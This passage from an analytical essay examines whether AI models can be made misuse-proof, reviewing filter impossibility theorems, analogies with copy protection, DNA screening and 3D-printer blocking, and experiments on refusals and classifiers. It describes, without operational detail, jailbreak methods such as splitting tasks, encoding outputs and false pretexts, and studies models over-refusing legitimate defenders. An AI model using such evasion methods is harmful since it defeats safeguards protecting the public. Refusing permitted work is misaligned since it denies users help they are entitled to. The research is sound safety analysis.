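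Under these assumptions, the developer must permit either all texts or none. Suppose she permits a cake recipe and forbids a bomb recipe. Some reversible transformation turns the bomb recipe into the cake recipe. The cake recipe could therefore be an encoded bomb recipe, so she must forbid it too.

The theorem depends mostly on forbidding a text because somebody *might* be able to decode it into something harmful. It also depends on the filter reading only the answer. If the user had to describe the disguise to the model, a filter that also read the request would have some evidence of it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply to systems that consider both requests and answers, though they think such systems would still face undecidability. They also admit that models in 2023 might not follow complicated instructions reliably enough to satisfy the first assumption, although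 tools for running code could change that.

This theorem is consistent with the existence of a perfect list for every length, because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, while Glukhov and colleagues let the set depend on what the recipient can decode.

### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

A filter could judge every text correctly and still fail if a user splits a harmful task into harmless requests, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's pathogen case. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until she pays but can be built from individually harmless functions. They extend the argument to every harmful text, since all of them consist of parts that a useful model has to permit, down to the letters of the alphabet.

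As Glukhov and colleagues point out, the example of the letters also shows the weakness of the argument, because someone who knows how to arrange letters into a malicious program already has the program. The user must supply the structure, so how much the model contributes depends on how much of the difficulty is in producing the parts.

Their follow-up tries to measure that contribution. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stop asking whether each answer is permissible and ask how much a set of answers teaches an adversary. They take a harmful question and compare the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before (*p*<sub>0</sub>) and after (*p*<sub>1</sub>) he has used the model:

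$$\text{leakage}=p_1\,\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 when the probability rises from 10% to 90%, but 0.02 when it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. Both are ninefold increases, but the formula gives more weight to the first because an adversary who ends up at 0.9% still hardly knows the answer.

A developer can then set a limit, ε, on the expected leakage from one answer, even for the most revealing question an adversary could ask. If every answer meets the limit, *k* answers from separate conversations leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. When that term is zero, a developer can guarantee that a hundred answers leak no more than 1 in total by setting ε to 0.01. A filter that labels each text "safe" or "unsafe" can't offer this guarantee against an adversary who assembles something harmful from separate answers.

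Filtering can make a model much less useful to innocent users. Glukhov and colleagues construct a filter that returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing useful, where *t* is ε divided by the worst leakage that a single unfiltered answer could cause. If that worst leakage is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, *t* is 2%, so innocent users lose 98% of the model's value wherever the developer applies the filter.

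That filter is crude, but the paper also proves a bound for every filter that meets the limit. An innocent user can learn at most ε plus two other quantities from an answer. One is how much of what she wants to know would still be unknown to someone with the adversary's knowledge. The other is how far the answer would move the adversary towards a harmless conclusion.

Of these results, this one comes closest to proving claim (b), that usefulness and resistance to misuse trade off. If a model teaches a terrorist almost nothing, a vaccine researcher who needs nearly the same facts can't learn much from it either, but someone asking about the causes of the First World War still can learn a great deal. Under the theorem, the loss of usefulness therefore depends on how much the knowledge a legitimate user needs overlaps with the knowledge an attacker needs, and measuring that overlap is a separate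 problem. Even computing the leakage requires assumptions about what adversaries already believe.

### Filters with less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, in which the text does contain the evidence of harm but the filter can't extract it in time. Their main theorem is about a filter that reads requests before they reach the model. The filter's designer can try out the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights during use. The filter must pass nearly all innocent requests and run significantly faster than the model. They justify the speed condition by asking why anyone with an equally powerful filter wouldn't use it in place of the untrusted model.

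They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long, preset amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions, as is normal in cryptography.

Under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there exist a model and a source of harmful requests that succeed on that model and that no filter of this kind can distinguish from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to finish a computation that the filter can't.

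The theorem establishes that a model with this weakness exists, but not that GPT-5 or any other product has it. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts (programs that handle digital money) in 2016. The theorem is a good reason not to promise that an outside filter will work for every possible model. It isn't evidence about how often criminals get past the filters that companies use.

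Two related theorems don't require the filter to be faster than the model. They cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. However, they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key with him. That could happen if somebody had sabotaged the model, but the assumption doesn't fit a criminal using an ordinary chatbot.

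Ball and colleagues prove that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. They construct both the model and the standard of harm so that no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The result is most relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of clients. They accept that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the answer.

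The paper concludes that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that filters outside the model won't make it safe. This is poor support for claim (c), that defences inside the model are of little value, because it suggests that developers should put more judgment into the model. But the theorems don't show that this would work, and they leave open how well a filter with access to the model's internals could do. Even a model with excellent judgment wouldn't receive the web page behind a phishing link.

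Researchers have also proved positive results about untrusted models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a way of combining several models by comparing the probabilities they give to possible outputs. Its guarantee requires only that some fraction of the models be safe, even if nobody knows which ones, but the method often gives no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers and still keeps the risk below a threshold. Both methods are better suited to protecting against an unsafe model than against a malicious user, because even safe models will write an innocent-looking email for a criminal.

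### Worst cases and averages

Most of the impossibility theorems are about the worst case. They prove that a filter fails on at least one text, request or model. A developer also needs to know how often the filter fails on what it normally judges.

Amer and colleagues prove that a filter can misjudge infinitely many texts and still rarely block a permitted output. For any policy, even an undecidable one, any probability distribution over the model's outputs, and any δ above zero, there is a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and has a probability of less than δ of blocking a permitted one. The proof uses a finite set of texts that accounts for more than 1 − δ of the probability. The filter passes the permitted texts in that set and blocks everything else. With δ = 0.001, it would wrongly block fewer than one output in a thousand. As with the perfect list, though, the proof shows only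 that such a filter exists. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build the filter for every finite set of texts.

Average error can also be misleading, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least harm that such an output does. If no use has a negative cost, then

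$$\text{expected loss per use}\;\ge\;\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Suppose one use in a million is an attack, half of those attacks succeed, and each success does 10 million units of harm. Attacks then succeed in only one use in two million, but the expected loss is at least 5 units per use. A filter can therefore have a very low average failure rate and still be inadequate for a subject like bioweapons.

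Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. The survey *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes methods that control how often a model declines to answer, but the guarantees hold only for a particular distribution of prompts, and attackers can change that distribution by rewording their prompts.

Experiments can't prove that perfect filtering is impossible. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters on a range of models with adversarial prompts. The rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, but levelled off above zero. We would expect this if perfect filtering were impossible, but also if the filters Dutt tested weren't very good.

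The theorems support claim (a), that nobody can make a general-purpose model misuse-proof, in the sense that no general method can guarantee a perfect filter for every policy and every model. The phishing email supports the same claim with far fewer assumptions. The theorems give little idea of how steep the trade-off in claim (b) is. The infinitely many permitted texts that a cautious filter must block might include much of biology, or they might all be texts that nobody would ever request.

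Claim (c) doesn't follow from any of these results. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but antivirus software is still worth installing.

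## How far the comparison with computers and other tools holds

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the computer only to illustrate their point, but companies and governments have spent decades trying to build tools that block bad uses, and a few of these tools seem to work. Antivirus software, for example, is an attempt to stop people from doing particular things with a general-purpose computer.

### Copy protection and app stores

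The writer and activist Cory Doctorow, in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), argued that computers can't be made impossible to misuse. Every bank robber drives away on four wheels, he said, but no lawmaker would try to redesign the wheel, because nobody can make one that is useful to everyone except bank robbers. A lawmaker might well ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thought computers were much more like wheels, but lawmakers were treating them like cars, with features they could order removed.

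The same computer can run a spreadsheet and a program that copies films, so a manufacturer can't stop the copying by removing a part. The manufacturer has to add software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks some of it, and has to prevent the owner from deleting that software. Doctorow said that "we don't know how to build the general purpose computer" that runs everything except the programs somebody dislikes, and that the nearest thing to it is a computer with spyware. This problem is separate from undecidability, since even a perfect scanner would be useless if the owner could switch it off.

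Doctorow's evidence was copy protection. In the days of floppy disks, software companies had their programs check for a sign that the user had paid, such as a hidden section on the original disk, a device that plugged into the computer, or a bulky manual. Pirates edited the check out of the program, and paying customers were left with backups that didn't work. Film and music companies later encrypted their files and supplied a player that unlocked them only under certain conditions. But the player needed the key, so the key was somewhere on the customer's computer. A 1996 treaty led to laws against extracting such keys or telling anyone how to do it, but according to Doctorow, copying kept getting easier.

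Doctorow gives no failure rate for copy protection, but a rate would mean less here than for most safeguards, because one expert who breaks the protection can give the unlocked copy to everybody else. Much of the harm fell on customers. Sony, for example, put software on 6 million music CDs that hid itself from the computer's owner and shut down programs trying to read the songs. Doctorow was campaigning against such measures, and he doesn't estimate how many people bought music because finding a cracked copy was too much trouble. His history is therefore better evidence that copy protection can't stop copying than that it has no effect.

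App stores fit Doctorow's argument less well. In most countries an iPhone runs only apps that Apple has approved, which probably keeps a lot of malicious software off people's phones. But it also gives Apple the kind of control he warned about. Apple charges many developers a commission of up to 30%, and in 2017 it removed apps from its Chinese store that people had used to get around state censorship. An app store also blocks programs, not particular uses of them, so anyone can still type Howard's blackmail threat into the phone's built-in email app.

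### Banknotes

Many colour photocopiers won't copy money. They look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles that many countries add to their banknotes, as the Cambridge security researcher Steven Murdoch explains in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006). Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* reports that the pattern was both necessary and sufficient to stop the copier that researchers tested. A mailing-list post from the time, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, confirms that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough. The copier can therefore block banknotes without having to recognise money, because it only looks for a mark that is put there for this purpose and hardly ever appears on anything else.

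Image editors, printers and scanners use a different method, the Counterfeit Deterrence System. Murdoch lists Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that included it, and says even their programmers didn't know how it worked. The system comes from the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group of 32 central banks and note-printing authorities. According to the CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system prevents computers from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected note, manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, and ordinary users notice no difference. The group gives no failure rates and describes the system as one of several layers of protection.

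Central banks have paid for much of this. In the early years they gave the software to manufacturers for free, according to a Slashdot post by securitas, *27 Central Banks Push Anti-Counterfeit Software*. Digimarc, the company that seems to have written the software, still works for them. Digimarc (2026) reported that the central banks' budget for its work was $1.8 million lower in 2025 than in 2024.

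Banknotes are unusually easy to protect in this way. Central banks design the notes, so they can add whatever mark machines detect most reliably. A counterfeit has to look like a real note, which limits how far a counterfeiter can alter the image to fool the detector. Very few people have a good reason to print a realistic banknote.

The system doesn't really contradict Doctorow, either. A photocopier does one job, so it is closer to the car in his comparison than to the wheel. Even if a computer's version of Photoshop blocks images of banknotes, the computer can still run another image editor that doesn't.

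### Orders for DNA

Unlike photocopiers, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers. Biologists send them a genetic sequence and receive the molecule by post. Many of the large companies compare each sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and also check who is ordering. If a sequence matches a dangerous virus, an employee can ask what the DNA is for and confirm that the customer works at a laboratory that studies the virus. The company can then sell a vaccine researcher DNA that it would refuse to sell to a stranger. The companies pay most of the cost of these checks, including the staff time spent on false alarms.

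This screening has large gaps. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT reported that 36 of 38 companies had sent it fragments of the 1918 influenza virus after the group disguised its orders in simple ways. An attacker can split a sequence across several orders, much as he can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions for a chatbot. He can also rewrite the sequence, and in 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

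A laboratory with a benchtop machine that makes DNA doesn't have to order it from anyone. In his 2023 essay, Howard accepts that securing all of these machines would be a big job, but considers it much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers.

### 3D printers and gun parts

New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could bring the photocopier's approach to 3D printers. The laws are aimed at home-made guns, which police find hard to trace because they have no serial numbers. Software would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject any that were too similar (Lieb, 2026, *‘It’s not going to work’*).

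Neither law requires any blocking yet. New York's requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a study group decides that the technology isn't feasible. California's governor signed AB 2047 on September 26. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the standards organisation ASTM International must publish a standard for the technology before the main requirement can take effect, and the state's Department of Justice must then decide whether that standard shows blocking to be feasible. If ASTM publishes nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the requirement may never take effect. Earlier versions of the bill would have made manufacturers certify every model, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

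Under the June version of the bill, the state would have set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, but it couldn't have required a false-negative rate of zero, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The legislators wanted to make guns harder to print, which is a much weaker aim than making a printer that nobody can misuse.

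Bruce Schneier's *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026) cites Doctorow and calls this the same problem as copy protection. Much of it also comes from missing context. Michael Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D-printing company, points out that even expensive engineering software can't tell whether a spring is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Lieb quotes a critic who expects an S-shaped wall hanger to resemble the part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

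A printer could instead check each file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, against a list of known gun files. But any small change to the file alters the hash, and a designer can easily make one that doesn't affect how the part works. Software that compares shapes could catch some of these altered versions, and one company that develops it told Lieb that the technology is ready. However, the looser the match, the more door parts and wall hangers the software will also block.

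A 3D printer receives a list of movements rather than a picture of the object, so it has very little information from which to identify what it is printing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, shows that the list for one simple rectangular part has 173,490 lines, and argues that the small computers in many printers couldn't work out the shape from it. The check would have to run on the internet or in the software that prepares the design. Owners could then get around it, since most 3D printers run on open-source software that anyone can edit. Weinberg contrasts this with paper printers, which are made by a small number of companies that actively stop customers from modifying them. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, had proposed copying Photoshop's banknote check for gun files, but expected open-source software to be much more of a challenge.

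Supporters can reply that many people who print guns aren't experts. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, mentions a teenager in San Jose whom police found with 27 finished or nearly finished guns. A block might well stop a teenager who only knows how to download a file and press "print". EFF answers that once an expert posts an altered file, the teenager can download it. Nobody can tell who is right until printers include the technology, which manufacturers and their customers would pay for. Colorado instead chose to punish people who knowingly print working guns, as Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. That approach is close to what Howard wants for AI.

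### Encryption

In the early 1990s, the US government tried to control who could receive encryption, a general-purpose technology. It treated encryption products as munitions and tightly limited their export, so Americans could use products at home that they couldn't share abroad. The Clinton administration loosened many of these controls later in the decade. Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, compares the encryption controls with the limits the government put on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (2026).

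Regulators could easily recognise strong encryption by the length of its key. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one by trial and error in about eight days, using around 120 workstations. Exportable encryption was therefore weak, but programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves because the mathematics was public.

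American software companies complained that they were losing foreign sales, and their customers abroad got worse protection. Some of the harm came much later. In 2015, security researchers discovered that many websites still supported the weak export versions, and that an attacker could force some visitors' browsers to use them.

The US export rules on encryption depended mainly on where the customer was, but the government treated some foreign customers, notably banks, more favourably than others. These distinctions did little to stop criminals abroad, who could use strong encryption written outside the United States without applying for a licence.

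### What the successes have in common

These cases suggest that blocking works when the forbidden thing has a fixed, recognisable form and few legitimate uses, or when somebody at a checkpoint knows the customer.

| | Fixed form? | Few legitimate uses? | Check on the customer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying banknotes | Yes, with a mark added on purpose | Yes | No | Apparently good |
| Ordering pathogen DNA | Partly, since people can split or rewrite it | Yes | Yes | Poor against disguised orders |
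| Copying films and software | Yes, until someone removes the protection | No | Proof of purchase only | Poor |
| Printing gun parts | No | No, many harmless parts look similar | No | Untested |
| Exporting strong encryption | Yes, the key length | No | Mainly location, with favourable treatment for banks and some others | Poor |

The pattern fits most of the cases, but not pathogen DNA, or at least not well. Pathogen DNA has few legitimate uses and companies check who is buying it, yet Esvelt's group got past the checks at nearly all of them. The form of a forbidden item matters less than whether a user can change it and still get what he wants. A counterfeit banknote is useless if it is changed too much, but a gun part only has to work, and fragments of a virus are still useful to someone who can join them together.

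Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since nobody has published a failure rate for the most successful one. If the pattern does hold for AI models, though, phishing emails should be nearly impossible to block, because they have no fixed form and look like millions of legitimate emails. Instructions for making a nerve agent should be easier to block, because the molecule is fixed and few people need to make it. But the instructions can be written in any language or in Morse code and carry no mark like a banknote's, so whatever blocks them has to work from their meaning.

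### How a model differs from a computer

An ordinary computer can't refuse to send a blackmail threat, because nothing in an email program depends on what the message means. A language model's answer does depend on the meaning of the request, so developers can train the model not to write the threat, even in wordings that nobody has put on a list. This counts against the comparison where the text itself reveals the harm, but not in the case of the phishing email, where it doesn't. Responding to meaning also lets a malicious user deceive the model by pretending to be a novelist or a security tester, which has no equivalent with a photocopier.

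Doctorow's argument also relies on people being able to run their own programs. A computer that can run a spreadsheet can run nearly any other program, so the manufacturer has no separate ability to leave out. A model gets its abilities from training, so its developer can try to leave out virology, as a carmaker might leave out a hands-free phone, and researchers can measure how useful the remaining model is. This also counts against the comparison. But a user who has the weights of an open model can retrain it and perhaps teach it the missing subject, much as the owner of a 3D printer can replace its software. For open-weight models, retraining therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim at least as much as it weakens it.

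The difference that most weakens the claim is who controls the machine. In Doctorow's argument the user owns the computer, so a manufacturer has to hide any check from her or defend it against her. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so she can't delete the classifier that guards it. The provider can also fix a jailbreak after it has spread, whereas a film stays unprotected once someone has broken its copy protection. And the provider can ask who its customers are, as companies that sell synthetic DNA do.

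This arrangement involves surveillance, a drawback Doctorow would recognise. The provider screens every request to its model, which is very similar to a phone company monitoring every call in case a customer is committing bank fraud. Weinberg notes that nobody requires phone companies to do that.

The comparison with computers is therefore close for an open-weight model, the kind Howard wanted to protect, but rather loose for a hosted one. For hosted models, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has to rest on the phishing email example instead.

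## Experiments on refusals and safety classifiers

Any model that can write emails can write a phishing email, but experiments are needed to find out how many harmful requests safeguards stop in practice and how many legitimate users they turn away. Researchers sort requests into harmful and harmless ones, send both to a model, and count how many harmful requests it answers and how many harmless ones it refuses.

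### Two error rates and the curve between them

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, and the under-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers. Either rate means little alone, because a model that refuses everything has an under-refusal rate of zero. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a test about national security and public safety, therefore measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The fairest tests match each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so that a model can't do well just by avoiding the topic.

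A developer can make a classifier stricter by lowering its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one performs like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 15% |

Plotting the two percentages against each other for every possible threshold gives what statisticians call an ROC curve. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier along the curve, towards fewer under-refusals and more over-refusals. The gap between the two percentages can't exceed the total variation distance, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests limits how high the curve can go.

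As a classifier's threshold gets lower, it usually blocks more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. In a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 350 more harmful requests and blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, or about 54 harmless requests per harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 130,000 more harmless ones, or over 3,200 per harmful one.

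A developer can also improve the curve. If better training data produces a classifier that blocks 97% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, both error rates fall. Claim (b), that usefulness and resistance to misuse trade off, is almost trivially true of one classifier with an adjustable threshold, but whether it is true of the technology as a whole depends on how much better the curves can get.

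Comparisons between models often mix up a model's trade-off curve between safety and over-refusal with the point its developer chose on that curve. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, cite OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but are safe. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.89, so safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Pattison and colleagues think the trade-off looks structural. But we would see the same correlation if most developers had similar curves and had chosen different points on them, so it doesn't show that nobody can build a model with a better curve.

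Somebody also has to decide which requests are harmless, and people can reasonably disagree. Pattison and colleagues had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In most of them the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority to impose it, or had a justified exception. Eighteen configurations of recent models, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused 75.4% of the requests in which the researchers thought breaking the rule was defensible. Most answers discussed what was wrong with the rule, but the models still usually declined to help. A company that never wants its model to help anyone break a rule would count these refusals as correct, and the model's over-refusal rate would be much lower by that standard.

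### Defenders in a hacking contest

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by collecting requests in a setting where everyone has a legitimate purpose. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, did this at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, all at the company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 conversations in which a student asked one of three 2024 models for help once: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

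| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
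| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

The models refused most often on system hardening, one of the most defensive tasks in the contest. Hardening a system means closing off its weaknesses before an attacker can use them. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained one of 11 words such as "exploit" or "payload". They also refused more often when a student said that she was on the defending team or had permission.

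Since every request came from a legitimate user, differences in purpose can't explain these results. The models were responding to something in the text, but forbidden words can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the 11 words, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests that contained none.

Campbell and colleagues checked this by training simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured accuracy as the probability that a program ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a statement of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used a numerical summary of the request's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have refused requests whose meaning was close to that of an attack.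 This mistake is more sophisticated than matching words and probably harder to fix, because defenders do ask for the same things as attackers. For example, one student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network in order to train a team, and an intruder could use the same tool.

The result about authorisation is the most surprising and the least certain. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, the refusal rate in that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second attempt, and the researchers retried only the refused requests. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, when a request contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply only about ten such requests.

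Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. A model can reasonably ignore a claim that anyone can make, but treating it as a warning sign makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. We can't learn whether they do from a contest full of defenders.

The overall rate of 12.2% includes polite deflections and answers too vague to use as well as outright refusals, although Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, describes them all as outright refusals. The researchers counted these answers automatically by searching for typical phrases. On a sample of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, whereas human readers labelled 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer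 about malware might well contain, so the 34.3% for malware analysis may be particularly inflated.

The percentages describe models that are now about two years old, but LatchBio found the same problem in much newer models, with more refusals of legitimate biology than of threats. Campbell and colleagues also had no harmful requests to compare with, so they could measure how often models refused legitimate requests but not how often they answered harmful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about three times as many defenders as Llama did. It may also have stopped far more attackers, or it may just have been worse at telling the two apart.

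### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that decides whether to refuse by how a request sounds can give information to one person and refuse the same information to another. Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's two-stage safe-completion training, which tries to avoid this by judging the information in the model's answer.

In the first stage, OpenAI gives an existing model a request and the written safety policy for that subject, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the model learns to reason about the policy without being shown it. It learns to answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest an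 alternative.

In the second stage, the model writes new answers, and the reward for each is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. Borderline violations get a safety score between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or explaining why the model won't help. Suppose a complete answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.18. A general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, and a curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the overview.

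OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. The test used to be whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model can now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but it still refuses to help a user who says outright that he wants to blow up a building.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. According to an automated grader, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful than the other version's on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. In a second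 comparison, GPT-5's answers were safe more often than those of the older o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion version of the smaller model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. GPT-5's policy-breaking answers were also milder than o3's. The grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

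These results suggest that the curve improved, but by less than the largest numbers imply. On OpenAI's scale, a plain refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. So a model that suggests alternatives will score higher than one that just refuses, even if the user gets nothing he asked for. This probably explains much of the gain on malicious prompts. The gain on dual-use prompts, which is more relevant to legitimate users, was small.

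The automated grader also used OpenAI's own policy to decide what was safe. To check the grader's results, OpenAI showed people 2,000 pairs of answers without telling them the policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

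Judging the answer makes a model more consistent because the wording of the request matters less, but it doesn't give the model more information about who is asking. A fireworks technician could have got the pyrotechnic figures from o3 by wording the question suitably, but gets only a polite partial refusal from GPT-5.

### Scoring what a request would do

Before training a model to judge either requests or answers, a developer has to decide what it should allow. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way of doing this for cybersecurity. They were mostly at Irregular, an AI security company, and had some funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They ask experts to ignore what the user says about his purpose and to rate the technical content of a request on five dimensions:

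- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could do, and how likely that is.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would contain.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve somebody's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often defenders make requests like this one.

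One of their examples asks an AI agent to use a set of cloud credentials to find every stored file with a name that suggests passwords or keys, download the files and delete the last day's activity logs. The experts rated it like this:

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | The agent would do the core work of stealing credentials |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Stolen credentials could open the way to bigger breaches |
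| Technical complexity | Low to moderate | It takes only ordinary cloud operations |
| Defensive benefit | Limited | Only a rare audit or investigation would involve this |
| Expected frequency | Low | Defenders don't normally delete their logs |

Linder and colleagues sent this request to three leading models with two different introductions. All three refused one version and complied with the other. Under the framework, both versions get the same ratings and so the same decision.

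That decision depends on the policy as well as the ratings. The strictest sample policy allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, so it would rule this one out. More permissive policies also take the other dimensions into account. Taken literally, the strictest policy would also rule out converting pictures between formats, which the experts rated as having almost no defensive benefit, so a developer would have to apply it only to requests about security.

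The dimensions roughly correspond to the quantities in the threshold rule. Contribution, risk and complexity describe the harm *H* of helping an attacker, and defensive benefit is part of *B*, the loss from refusing a legitimate user. Complexity matters because an attacker gains little from an answer he could easily have found online. A low frequency of legitimate use is only weak evidence that the probability of harm is high, because many legitimate administrative tasks are also rare.

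This makes the framework useful for exposing a developer's assumptions, but it is less of an experiment than the others. Linder and colleagues rated requests by hand and leave automatic ratings to future work. Their experts disagreed on some cases, such as whether a particular way of extracting data requires one to three years of experience or more than three. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker who splits his work across several requests may get a low rating for each. Linder and colleagues accept that developers would need other controls to catch him.

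### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The clearest measurements of both errors come from Anthropic, because its researchers set their classifiers to a chosen false-alarm rate and then paid people to break them.

Sharma and colleagues started with a prototype tuned to be as hard to break as possible. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question on a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but nobody got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the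 prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product.

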